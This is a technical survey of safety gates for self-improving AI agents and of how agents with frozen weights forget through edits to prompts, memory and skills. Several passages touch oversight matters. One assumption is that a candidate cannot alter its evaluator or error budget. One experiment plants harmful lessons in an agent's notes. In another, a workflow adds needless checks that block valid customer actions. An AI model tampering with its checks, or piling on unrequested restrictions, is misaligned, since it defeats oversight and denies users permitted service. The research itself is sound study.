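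Wu and colleagues offer another partial solution. The developer freezes the candidate, then draws a new random sample, with replacement, from a large fixed pool of cases. The test is valid for accuracy on that pool even if earlier candidates were tested on some of the same cases. It does not show that the gain extends beyond the pool, and the system may have adapted to the pool after many rounds of feedback.

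### An error budget for the whole run

PACE, the betting gate described earlier, limits the risk of a false acceptance for each candidate separately. With a 5% limit, 100 candidates that bring no gain could lead to five false acceptances on average. *Statistical Gödel Machines*, by Wu and colleagues, instead limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test.

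Let $\mu_k$ be the true gain of the candidate in the k-th test. An acceptance is false if $\mu_k \le 0$. Before each test, the developer sets its error rate $\alpha_k$, and all these rates together may not exceed a budget δ. The test must be valid given everything that has happened so far, so a candidate that brings no gain passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{at least one false acceptance, ever}) \le \delta$$

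The proof uses the union bound, which says that the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

$$\Pr\Big(\bigcup_k F_k\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k \Pr(F_k) \;\le\; \sum_k \mathbb{E}[\alpha_k] \;\le\; \delta$$

Here $F_k$ is the event that the k-th test leads to a false acceptance. The tests don't have to be independent of each other, and a candidate may depend on all earlier results. A developer who does not know how many tests there will be can use

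$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)} = \delta\left(\frac1k-\frac1{k+1}\right)$$

These rates sum to at most δ because each negative term in the sum cancels the next positive one. With δ = 0.05, the first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. A failed test still uses up its share of δ.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's true score never falls during the run. This requires that the score and the distribution of cases stay fixed, that the candidate cannot alter the evaluator or the record of the budget, and that each test checks for improvement. If each test only shows that a candidate is not worse by more than a margin, the same budget makes errors rare, but the permitted losses can add up.

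The guarantee covers the overall score but not each old task. For each protected task, the developer can add a non-inferiority test against the original version and include its error rate in the budget. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, no protected task then falls more than the margin below its original score, however many updates the gate accepts.

Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with an earlier guarantee of this kind, because BAC with an unlimited window also bounds the chance of any bad approval.

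### How the guarded rules performed

Wu and colleagues tested the budget on a program that calculates 36 integrals numerically. Its one setting is the number of intervals into which it divides each integral, and its score is the share of integrals it gets right to within a tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 proposed changes to the setting. The simplest rule adopted a change if it did better on a screening test of eight randomly drawn integrals. The guarded rules added a confirmation test on up to 1,024 further draws. With a tolerance of 0.001, the results were:

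| Rule | Runs with a non-improving update | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation, 5% error rate each time | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, budget for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Every run that went wrong under screening included an update that did real harm, but the final score was only about two points lower because later updates usually repaired the damage. The budgeted rule needed nearly nine times as many comparisons as screening. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening made no errors and reached the same final score as the guarded rules, using less than a third as many comparisons as the budgeted rule.

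In this experiment, the budget had no advantage over separate 5% tests. In a second set of simulations, with invented gains and losses, separate tests accepted at least one non-improving update in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the budget did so in 0.2% or less. But nearly all the non-improving updates it rejected were harmless because they had no effect. The budget also accepted fewer useful updates. When a useful update gained 0.10 on the simulation's scale, the budget accepted 0.3 useful updates per run, compared with 1.3 for separate tests.

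In a small run with a real image classifier, the gate adopted the first candidate after it gained 11.9 points on 25,000 confirmation draws. The second candidate scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent during development, but in confirmation it did better on 401 cases and worse on 405, so the gate kept the incumbent.

### What a lifetime guarantee costs

Later tests have smaller error rates and therefore need more evidence. The safe sample-size bound that Wu and colleagues give, applied to a true gain of two points with δ = 0.05 and 80% power, asks for about 51,000 paired cases at the first test and 82,000 at the tenth. The approximate formula for paired tests gives much smaller numbers if the two versions differ in correctness on 10% of cases:

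| Test | Error rate | Safe bound | Paired formula, 10% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 51,000 | 2,000 |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 82,000 | 4,300 |

The safe bound allows for disagreement on every case. With disagreement on only 10% of cases, the variance is a tenth as large. The rest of the saving comes from replacing a guaranteed inequality with the normal approximation. An exact test on the discordant pairs, which Wu and colleagues used for the image classifier, gets most of this saving and keeps the guarantee.

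Even with the paired formula, the first ten tests together need about 35,000 cases. A developer who knows there will be exactly ten tests can set the error rate for each at 0.5%, which reduces the total to about 29,000.

If the number of cases per test cannot grow, the gate gradually stops accepting anything. In the simulation with invented gains, each confirmation test used at most 512 observations. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 28.7% chance of passing at a 5% error rate, but only a 4.6% chance at the tenth test's rate. No other test could have raised that 4.6% above 14.6% with the same data. Wu and colleagues prove that in this setting the gate will accept only finitely many updates, however long it runs. ZayxShawn found a similar problem in experiments with prompts, where a correction across rounds sometimes kept the gate from accepting the one real improvement.

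Two papers from 2026 address questions that the error budget leaves unresolved. Wu and colleagues describe SEA (Sengupta, *Self-evolving agents with anytime-valid certificates*, July) as a broader agent design that combines a fixed error budget with tests that can stop early. One of SEA's controllers reuses Wu and colleagues' method for spending the budget. SEA does not prove that the whole system is safe when an agent's updates change the tasks it later encounters, which would break the assumption of a fixed distribution.

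*Safe harness self-evolution*, by Cai and colleagues, followed in September and derives guarantees for runs of limited length. It distinguishes two reasons why a system may stop improving: the proposer may no longer produce better candidates, or the gate may have too little data to detect them. Adding test cases helps only with the second problem.

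## How a system with frozen weights can still forget

Several of the gates described so far judge edits to an agent's prompts or skills while its weights stay the same. Such a system can still forget, because its behaviour depends on that text as well as on the model, and an edit can make it worse at something it used to do well.

### What stays fixed and what changes

Let x be a user's request, s the text that the harness stores, and r(s, x) the part of that text that the harness gives the model along with the request. The chance of a correct answer is

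$$A(x; s) = P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid r(s,x),\, x)$$

With θ frozen, the model assigns the same probabilities whenever it receives the same full input. A text update replaces s with a new text s′, so the model may receive a different input for an old request. If A(x; s′) is lower than A(x; s), the system has regressed even though its weights haven't changed.

The same weights can perform very differently in different harnesses. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the CLE Team ran six models in each of two agent harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, on a long series of professional assignments. When the agents could revise failed work once, they passed an average of 28.2% of the levels in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, passed 27.3% in Hermes-Agent and 10.0% in OpenClaw. The harnesses differ in more than what they remember, so these gaps measure the effect of the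 whole harness, not just its memory.

Frozen weights make some losses easy to undo. If the developer has saved the old text, restoring it brings back the old behaviour, apart from random variation between runs. Removing all the stored text brings back whatever the model could do without it. But going back to an old version discards everything the system has learned since, and an ability that came only from stored text can't be recovered without a copy of that text.

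*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) uses "catastrophic forgetting" only for damage from training and calls competition between items in a prompt "in-context interference". The distinction helps a developer find the cause of a loss, but a large loss is equally catastrophic for the user whether it comes from the text or the weights.

### Learning in text

Text updates take four main forms:

- Prompt learning rewrites the standing instructions that the model receives with every request.
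- Memory stores facts, past events or lessons, and the harness retrieves the entries that seem relevant to a request.
- A skill library holds skills, written as instructions or as program code.
- Workflow learning changes the sequence of model calls, tools and checks that the system runs.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) lists some of the best-known examples. In Reflexion, an agent writes feedback to itself after an attempt and uses it in the next one. Voyager builds a library of executable skills, and Agent Workflow Memory derives routines from successful runs. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) write in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* that such methods all improve a piece of natural-language text that guides a frozen model.

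A soft prompt is a short series of vectors, not text, that the system inserts before the vectors for the user's words. Training adjusts these vectors by gradient descent while the rest of the model stays frozen. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each add 81,920 trainable parameters, which a developer can't read or correct by hand. Learning a soft prompt therefore counts as a weight update, and training the same vectors further on a new task can worsen performance on an old one. As with adapters, a developer can avoid this by keeping separate vectors for each task.

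### Six ways to lose an ability

Suppose that a travel company uses an agent to handle bookings, and that the agent improves its own text as it works.

The simplest loss comes from overwriting an instruction. The prompt contains the line "Reply in the customer's language". Staff complain that they can't read some of the conversations, so the agent changes the line to "Reply in English". This solves the new problem, but customers who write in French no longer get an answer in French.

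Repeated summarising drops details more gradually. For example, a note might read "Refunds above €200 need a manager's approval, unless the airline cancelled the flight". The first summary shortens it to "Refunds above €200 need approval", and the agent starts to delay refunds for cancelled flights. The second shortens it to "Large refunds need approval", which loses the €200 limit.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of decline in simulated household, science, shopping and office tasks. Agents that kept condensing their experience into a text memory improved for a while or levelled off, and then got worse. Some ended up performing worse than the same agent with no memory. On the shopping tasks, condensed memories became less useful as they grew, but raw records of past runs did not. This suggests that the decline came from condensing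 the experience rather than from the amount of it.

If every summary kept each detail with a probability of 90%, about 35% of the details would survive ten summaries. Each summary would lose fewer details than the one before, because fewer would remain. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) instead predicts that errors grow faster than the number of summaries, because a stored mistake also affects which memories go into the next summary. Keeping the raw records avoids this, since the system can look up a dropped detail again. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), for example, the harness adds every interaction to a log file, and the agent writes its own notes and scripts from the log.

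Dilution leaves the old instruction unchanged but surrounds it with irrelevant text. For example, a travel-booking agent's prompt tells it to check that passports are valid for six months after the trip. The agent then adds 300 notes about hotel breakfasts and car hire to the prompt, and starts booking trips without checking the passports.

An agent can also follow the wrong note when two notes in its memory contradict each other. For example, one note places the check-in desk in Terminal 1, and a later note places it in Terminal 2 "today, because of repairs". The next day, the right answer is Terminal 1 again, but the agent may trust the newer note. If the desk had moved permanently, relying on the older note would be the mistake. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) uses these two situations to define stability in agent memory as keeping an established fact when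 the newer evidence is only temporary, and plasticity as adopting a lasting change.

Outdated values can lower a model's accuracy even when the newest one is clearly marked. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and Sun gave models a stream of values, with later entries replacing earlier ones, and then asked for the latest. The correct answer came directly before the question, but accuracy still fell towards zero as outdated values accumulated, dropping by roughly the same amount each time their number doubled.

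A system can also retrieve the wrong memory. Suppose the harness gives the model the five stored notes that most resemble a request, and a note on correcting the name on a ticket ranks fifth for questions about names. After the agent adds three notes on changing the date on a ticket, the name note drops to eighth for those questions, so the model no longer sees it.

The last mechanism is eviction from a full store. The skill library holds up to 30 skills, and the harness deletes the least-used one to make room for a new one. Nobody books skis in summer, so the harness deletes the ski-equipment skill in August, and the agent fails when the first winter customers arrive.

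Overwriting, summarising and eviction destroy text, so the developer needs a saved copy to recover it. With dilution, contradiction and wrong retrieval, the old text is still in the store, and the developer can often restore the ability by deleting the competing text or improving the search. Weight updates raise the same question of whether knowledge has been erased or is only unreachable, but it is easier to answer here because a person can read the stored text.

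A system can regress even when its stored notes stay the same. *Learning on the Job* cites an earlier finding that an agent using a memory written by a different model can do worse than one with no memory, partly because the notes contain shortcuts specific to the model that wrote them. A company that replaces its frozen model with a newer one may therefore have to rewrite its notes.

### The collapse of a long context

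*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of a model losing information when it rewrites its notes. The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, worked on tasks from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. It used an existing method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which the model rewrites all its accumulated notes at every step. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%.

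Without any notes, the agent scored 63.7%, so only 3.0 of the 9.6 points it lost had been gained from its notes. Losing the other 6.6 put it below that baseline, so it would have done better with no notes than with the summary. This was a single case, though. In the paper's main comparison, which has the same 63.7% baseline, Dynamic Cheatsheet scored 65.5%, so the method does not always do worse than no notes.

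The remedy, called ACE after the paper's title, keeps the notes as a list of separate entries instead of rewriting the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After a task, one model call draws lessons from what happened and another turns them into a few new entries. Ordinary program code then adds these to the list, so the language model cannot shorten the existing entries. A further step removes entries that are near-duplicates in meaning.

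Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld with and without these itemised edits:

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| No notes | 63.7 |
| ACE, rewriting all its notes each time | 67.3 |
| ACE, with itemised edits | 76.2 |

Itemised edits account for 8.9 points of the 12.5-point gain. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to keeping details that full rewriting would have lost. The collapse they observed makes that plausible, but they tested the agent on new tasks at the end of learning, not on tasks it had solved earlier, so the result can't separate better retention from better learning.

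Adding entries one by one protects old entries from careless rewriting, but it doesn't stop the agent from adding bad ones. On FiNER, a test of labelling terms in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without notes. ACE raised this to 76.7% when the model learned during the test and could see the correct answers afterwards, but lowered it to 67.3% when the model had to judge its own work. On a second financial test, ACE gained 11 points without seeing any correct answers, so the harm depends on how well the agent can tell success from failure.

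Zhang and colleagues also planted harmful lessons. With one at every step, accuracy on FiNER was 66.7%, four points below the model without notes. With one at every fifth step, it was 76.1%, close to the 78.3% that ACE reached without any. A few harmful lessons among many good ones did little damage, at least on this task.

The same paper's results show little sign of dilution. Accuracy on FiNER was 78.6% with notes capped at 10,000 tokens and 78.3% with notes capped at 100,000. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models, unlike people, do better with long, detailed notes than with short, general ones. They acknowledge that some tasks need only a brief instruction, and a weaker model may perform worse with a long text.

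### Four kinds of self-evolving agent

Yu and colleagues, whose formula for the damage from a small training step came up earlier, set out to measure forgetting in agents that change their workflow, skills, memory or weights. In each case they compared ordinary learning with a version that protected old abilities. The protected workflow learner received a list of the goals, output rules and precautions behind the original workflow. The protected skill library merged similar skills before deleting any, and the protected memory shielded entries that had repeatedly proved useful. For weights they used elastic weight consolidation. These are some of the scores on old tasks:

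| What the agent changed | Old tasks | Before new learning (%) | After, unprotected (%) | After, protected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow (GPT-5.1) | Simple customer service | – | 41.8 | 52.8 |
| Skills (GPT-5 nano) | Algebra | – | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| Memory (average of two models) | Three areas of mathematics | 83.9 | 81.6 | 83.3 |
| Weights (Llama 3.2 3B) | Anatomy questions | – | 68.9 | 70.3 |

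A dash marks a score missing from both the paper's text and its tables. Yu and colleagues put the workflow result in their abstract, but comparing 41.8% (unprotected) with 52.8% (protected) does not by itself show forgetting, because both scores come from workflows that had already changed. Both would have forgotten something if the original workflow scored 60%, but if it scored 42%, the unprotected version would have forgotten almost nothing and the protected one would have improved. Yu and colleagues describe a decline from the original, but we can't judge how serious it was without knowing its size.

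The design was otherwise sensible. Yu and colleagues had a language model sort customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company into simple and complex ones. They built a workflow on the simple tasks, made two copies, and let each copy adapt to a fifth of the complex tasks over at most three rounds. They then tested both copies on all 68 simple tasks and on the remaining complex ones.

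The percentages in the table weight the three companies equally. Counted by task, the unprotected workflow solved 27 of the 68 and the protected one solved 35. Yu and colleagues ran this test once, and the eight-task gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, assuming the two results are independent. The gap was similar with the smaller GPT-5 nano, where the unprotected workflow scored 46.8% and the protected one 55.7%.

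The protected workflow also did better on the complex tasks (33.4% against 23.9% with GPT-5.1). Its advantage was almost the same size on old and new tasks, which suggests that it was a better workflow in general, not only one that had forgotten less. Yu and colleagues' explanation fits both results. The unprotected workflow kept adding checks after failures on hard tasks. Each check made sense for the failure that prompted it, but together the checks rejected valid actions that looked slightly unusual and ended conversations that the agent could have saved.

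The skill experiment raises a similar doubt. The agent learned algebra, then geometry, then number theory, with a library of at most 30 skills. It could add up to three skills per round, so ten rounds were enough to replace the whole library. Yu and colleagues report that once number theory began, geometry skills went unused and were then dropped from the library. But protection helped most in number theory, where it raised the score from 85.4% to 87.8% with GPT-5 nano. Number theory came last, so no later subject could overwrite its skills. Merging similar skills probably improved the library as well as making it more durable.

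Only the memory experiment includes a score from before the new learning. Two frozen models built up notes on probability, elementary algebra and number theory before moving on to geometry. Yu and colleagues tested each model on 200 problems from each of the three old areas, before and after geometry. Average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, which is about 28 fewer correct answers out of 1,200. With protection, it fell to 83.3%.

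This is direct evidence of forgetting through text, because only the notes changed. The 2.3-point loss is far smaller than the collapse seen in early networks. If about 10% of the answers changed between correct and incorrect, the loss is 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment used only one random seed and one new subject. It also had no test with empty notes, so we can't tell how much of the 83.9% came from the notes.

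*Is One Score Enough?* (2026) compared several methods that update a memory after each task and found that forgetting generally increased with the number of updates. The methods often made good use of recent feedback, and later updates sometimes even improved performance on earlier tasks, but these gains tended not to last.

### Failing to learn

An agent that gains nothing from experience can look like one that forgets. In *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Hu (2026) studied agents that meet each task only once and must carry useful lessons to the next. He started from ACE and let the part that edits the notes keep its own memory. Neither of the two versions he tried on AppWorld reliably beat the ordinary method. In a test with a smaller model, one version wrote much longer notes and performed worse. Hu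 suggests that unchecked growth may hurt performance, as we would expect from dilution, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes.

Hu then moved to Toolathlon, a harder set of tasks that have less in common, where agents that kept notes did not consistently beat agents that learned nothing. To find out why, he examined 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had faults in the benchmark itself, and he also found good evidence of a mistake by the agent in only 35. He picked these tasks because agents often failed them, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is probably lower. But an agent that draws a lesson from a failure it did not cause is likely to write down a false rule, much like the ACE agent that had to judge its own financial answers.

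*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests agents over a much longer period. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent starts by reviewing updates to a chip design and ends by writing a notice to customers about the chip's faults. The harness keeps memories and skills from one task to the next. The best of the 17 configurations, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 42.2% of the levels with one attempt at each, and 47.7% when it could revise failed work after feedback.

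In the runs with feedback, the median configuration passed the first level in 62.5% of tasks and the fifth in only 8.3%. An agent that fails one level automatically fails all the later ones, so the pass rate cannot rise from one level to the next, and its fall is not a sign of forgetting. Among tasks in which an agent had passed the previous level, the median pass rate rose from 55% at the second level to 80% at the fifth. Agents reached the later levels only in the tasks that suited them best, so this rise does not show improvement either.

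The CLE Team points out that the exam does not isolate the value of what an agent remembers. To do that, they would have to run the exam again and clear the harness before each task. Measuring forgetting would take a different experiment, in which the agent returns to early tasks after finishing the late ones. The exam's software can already repeat parts of a task, so the experiment would mainly require more computing time. A full run with Claude Opus 5 and feedback took about 59 hours and cost $721.

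## Why elastic weight consolidation does not carry over to prompts

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly for training to move the weights that old tasks depend on. A developer whose agent learns by editing text might want to protect its important instructions in the same way. But EWC's penalty, which multiplies each weight's importance by its squared distance from its old value, estimates the damage to old tasks only under four conditions:

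1. The parameters are numbers that can change by any amount, so there is a distance between old and new values.
2. The developer can calculate how the old loss slopes or curves as each parameter changes.
3. Small changes have small effects, so a measurement made at the old values stays roughly right nearby.
4. Each parameter keeps its identity during later learning, so a stored importance still refers to the same thing.

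Weights satisfy these conditions as long as they don't move too far. Readable text satisfies none of them reliably.

### Words have no gradient

A prompt is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An editor can replace "refund" with "rebook" but can't move part of the way from one to the other, so the score has no derivative with respect to the choice of word.

Some methods for improving prompts use "textual gradients" instead. A language model reads a wrong answer, explains how the prompt should change, and then edits it. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this feedback behaves like a gradient. If it does, training on false answers should lower accuracy. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet false answer keys for science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic, and found no significant drop compared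 with training on the true answers. They suggest that the feedback mostly improves the format of answers or adds general advice, such as to reason step by step, and rarely adds anything learned from a particular question.

The tests could have missed a modest effect, since even the larger experiments, with 30 runs per setting, had only a 79% chance of detecting a large one. But EWC requires an estimate of the old loss's curvature as well as a direction for improvement on the new task, and textual feedback doesn't contain that estimate.

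### Small edits can have large effects

The number of words changed in a prompt is a poor measure of the damage done. If a travel agent's prompt contains the line "Do not book a flight before the customer confirms the price", deleting "not" reverses the instruction, while rewording the whole prompt may have little effect. When Melcer and colleagues had a model rephrase prompts without changing their meaning, the new prompts scored about as well as the originals.

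Distance in meaning might work better. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, represented each prompt as a vector, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. For pairs of prompts p and q at distance d, they then calculated

$$\gamma(d) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(R(p)-R(q))^2\right]$$

where R is a prompt's accuracy. If γ is small at short distances, similar prompts get similar scores. On FiNER, the financial labelling test, scores stayed correlated over about four times the distance that they did on AppWorld or on a test of turning financial formulas into code. Small changes in meaning therefore have fairly predictable effects on some tasks but not on others.

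Even on FiNER, this would protect only weakly against regressions. It concerns average accuracy, and two prompts with the same average can fail on different cases. A sentence and its negation may also have vectors that are close together, because they share nearly all their words.

Penalising certain kinds of edit is no easier. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) found that edits that made prompts more complex were associated with worse results in mathematics, while edits that added step-by-step structure were associated with better results in logical reasoning. These are correlations, but they suggest that no kind of edit is safe for every task.

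### Instructions have no fixed importance

EWC can use an importance stored for each weight because an update changes the weights' values but leaves the list of weights the same. Prompt edits, however, can add, split and merge instructions. If an agent combines its rule on refunds with its rule on cancellations, neither rule's stored importance clearly applies to the combined rule.

Additions are a bigger problem. Suppose the agent adds "Keep every reply under 50 words" and stops warning customers about visas. The old instructions are all unchanged, so a penalty on changing them would be zero. Regressions are therefore possible even when every existing line of a prompt is frozen, whereas freezing all of a model's weights rules out forgetting through weight updates. *Local Prompt Optimization* (2025) comes close to freezing part of a prompt: a model marks passages as likely causes of wrong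 answers, and the next step may edit only those. The other passages keep their wording, but not necessarily their effect.

The importance of one instruction also depends on the others. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five agent components: tools, planning, memory, structured reasoning and reflection, which is a prompt to check one's own work. These are the average scores for four of them with Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, over ten runs:

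| Components | Score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Tools | 0.233 |
| Tools and structured reasoning | 0.215 |
| Tools and reflection | 0.193 |
| Tools, structured reasoning and reflection | 0.220 |

Adding reflection to tools alone lowers the score by 0.040. The loss disappears when the system also uses structured reasoning, where reflection raises the score by 0.005, too small a gain to mean much. The effect also depends on the task and the model. Reflection raised the same model's accuracy on school mathematics from 22% to 33%, and in a single run it raised the 70-billion-parameter version's HotpotQA score from 0.369 to 0.441.

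Interactions don't always dominate. Liu found that adding up a separate effect for each component explained 92% of the variation among the 32 HotpotQA scores. But tools account for most of that variation, so the sum can fit well overall and still be wrong about whether a minor component helps or hurts. A developer with a margin of one or two points needs to get the minor effects right too.

Finally, a new base model can change what a prompt does without any edit. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites an older experiment in which one ordering of the examples in a prompt gave 88.7% accuracy with one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% with another. Recent studies mostly report smaller effects:

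- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimised prompts among 11 models. On average, accuracy ended up 1.4% below what the receiving model achieved with its ordinary prompt.
- *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) ran the same agent text on three models. Compliance with its instructions differed by 2.5 and 3.3 points for two of the three pairs, and not significantly for the third.
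- *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, though one of them worked on none of the five others.

EWC has the same limitation, since its importances are specific to one network. Text often transfers between models better. Moll and colleagues found that skill libraries written with one model could help another. But a penalty on edits is unaffected by a change of model, because the text stays the same.

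### Soft prompts

Soft prompts, which are trained vectors rather than words, do have gradients. Melcer and colleagues note that a developer with access to the model's weights can calculate them. The number and order of the vectors also stay fixed, so EWC applies directly.

This is a good reason to use EWC on soft prompts, but it doesn't extend the method to readable text. Training a soft prompt is a weight update, which a developer can't perform through an interface that only accepts text. The protected vectors are also hard to turn back into instructions, because replacing each one with the nearest real token could move it much further than the small distances over which EWC's estimate is accurate.

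### One penalty for four kinds of learning

In their study of agents that change their workflow, skills, memory or weights, Yu and colleagues describe all four kinds of learning with one formula. If R is whatever the agent changes, each update should minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{new}(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R, R_{old})$$

where Ω measures how far the update departs from whatever supported the old abilities. They then prove that, up to smaller terms, the penalty limits the damage:

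$$\Delta L_{old} \le \frac{c}{2\lambda^2}\; g^\top M^{-1} g$$

Here g is the gradient of the new loss and M is a matrix that describes the penalty near the old state. The constant c is large enough that the old loss curves at most c times as sharply as M in any direction. Doubling λ cuts the limit to a quarter.

For weights, the formula limits the damage. In the earlier two-weight example, M can equal the old loss's curvature, so c is 1. With λ = 1, the formula gives a limit of 5.05, far above the actual damage of 0.08. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.05 and the damage is 0.01.

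The proof assumes that the old loss is twice differentiable and has zero gradient at the current state, and that an update is a vector added to that state. These assumptions don't hold for workflows written in words and code, or for lists of notes. Subtracting one version of a prompt from another does not give a vector, and the loss has no second derivative with respect to a skill library. Yu and colleagues say that for text, M corresponds to a measure of difference that takes account of the agent's abilities, but they don't construct such a matrix. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for text.

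In their experiments, Yu and colleagues also treated weights differently from workflows, skills and memory. For weights, they used EWC with λ = 10,000 and estimated the importances from 100 samples. Their settings for the other three include no λ, and there they relied on practical rules that they describe as lightweight and specific to each setting. These rules may well help, but the evidence for them is the test scores, not the theorem.

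### Measuring importance by deletion

A developer can also estimate importance without a gradient, by deleting one instruction at a time and rerunning the tests. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives a small example. A prompt about how long some workers need for a job had three parts, and the experiment removed each part in turn and sampled five answers:

| Part removed | Answers that changed |
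|---|---|
| The puzzle's size and the workers' speeds | 1 of 5 |
| The requirement to convert units | 5 of 5 |
| An instruction to report a smaller number than the true one | 0 of 5 |

The last instruction had no effect because the model was already not following it. The first result is misleading because the model's default answer of one hour happened to be correct, even without the numbers needed to work it out. On this single case, the deletion test makes the essential part of the prompt look unimportant.

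Testing more cases removes such coincidences but costs more. For a prompt with 30 instructions and a probe set of 200 cases, with one run per case, the numbers are:

| What the developer tests | Versions of the prompt | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt | 1 | 200 |
| Each instruction deleted | 30 | 6,000 |
| Each pair deleted | 435 | 87,000 |
| Every combination | 1.07 billion | 215 billion |

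The first three rows add up to 93,200 runs, while comparing one candidate with the incumbent on the same cases takes 400. EWC's importances take much less computation because one gradient calculation gives a value for every weight.

Pairs matter because two instructions can produce the same behavior. Suppose a prompt contains both "Reply in the customer's language" and "Answer French customers in French". Deleting either one may leave French replies intact, so each looks unimportant, but deleting both breaks them. Small effects are also hard to detect, because with the standard error of 2.2 points calculated earlier for 200 cases, only differences of more than about four points can be distinguished from noise.

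*What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways deletion can mislead. If a remaining instruction refers to the deleted one, the test measures the effect of a broken document rather than the value of the instruction. Deletion also shortens the prompt, which can itself change the score. The paper's method removes only parts that no other part depends on, and compares plain deletion with replacing the part with neutral filler of the same length. It then averages each part's effect over many partly complete versions of the skill, an average known as the Shapley value. For 50 parts, 40 tasks and 10 orders of adding the parts, the full calculation takes 40,800 runs. Using fewer tasks per order and stopping early reduces this to about 1,900.

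Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, tested every combination of steps for three skills with 9 to 11 steps each, which took 512 to 2,048 versions per skill. Deleting one step at a time left many steps tied, while Shapley values ranked them more clearly. Some ties were to be expected because each version ran on only three cases and had only four possible scores. The effects of steps mostly added up, so a developer may often get a useful ranking without testing every combination. In *PIAST* (2025), deleting one example at a time identified harmful examples in a prompt about as well as Shapley values did on several benchmarks, but clearly less well on one.

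Deletion tests can therefore help a developer decide which instructions to shorten, remove or protect. But their results can't replace the stored importance estimates that EWC uses, because the next edit may change how much every other instruction matters. The tests also measure only the effect of removing an instruction, while a real update may reword it or add a conflicting one.

### Repairing text

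Prompt changes are easier to review than weight changes because a person can read each instruction. A reviewer who sees "Reply in the customer's language" change to "Reply in English" can guess that customers who don't speak English will be worse off, which nobody could guess from a list of changed weights.

A version history also lets a developer find and undo one bad edit. Suppose an old case passes with version 40 of a prompt and fails with version 56. If the results are repeatable and only one of the 16 edits changed the outcome, testing version 48 shows which half contains that edit, and three more tests identify it. The developer can then reverse it and keep the other 15, unless some of them depend on it. A saved copy of a network's weights also allows an exact return to an earlier version, but training spreads what the network learns across shared weights, so removing one learned change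 and keeping the rest is much harder.

A harness can also load an item only when it is relevant. Because a frozen model behaves the same whenever its full input is the same, a new skill for ski equipment can't harm a request about passports if the harness doesn't load the skill for that request. The developer can compare the old and new inputs for all 200 probe cases without running the model, and rerun only the cases whose input differs. If an agent works in several steps, a case can be skipped only if the input stays the same at every step. The comparison saves no reruns if the harness lists a short description of every skill in every prompt, because a new skill then changes every input.

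These advantages make a regression easier to trace and repair, but they don't reveal that one has happened. The search through 16 edits began with a case the developer already knew was failing. Comparing two versions shows which words changed, but not whether 300 harmless-looking notes will make the agent skip its passport check. Comparing inputs can rule out a regression for a request whose input is unchanged, but if the input has changed, the developer still has to run the agent to learn whether the answer got worse.

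*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compares rejecting harness edits that break previously solved tasks to what EWC does for weights. The purpose is the same, but a gate that rejects such edits tests behaviour, so it needs none of EWC's four conditions. The same gate can be used to check an edited sentence, a deleted memory or a new base model, though only on the cases it tests.

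## What regression gates have achieved on prompts, skills and agent code

Three experiments from 2026 put gates on agents with frozen weights. GRASP gives the best evidence, because its developers ran it with and without the gate. Regimes and a comparison by the company RELAI lack this control, but they show what can go wrong with a loose threshold and a small test. Gates have since become a normal part of the design. For example, *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) sets out a general framework for these systems and includes a test for regressions on held-out cases.

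### GRASP with and without its gate

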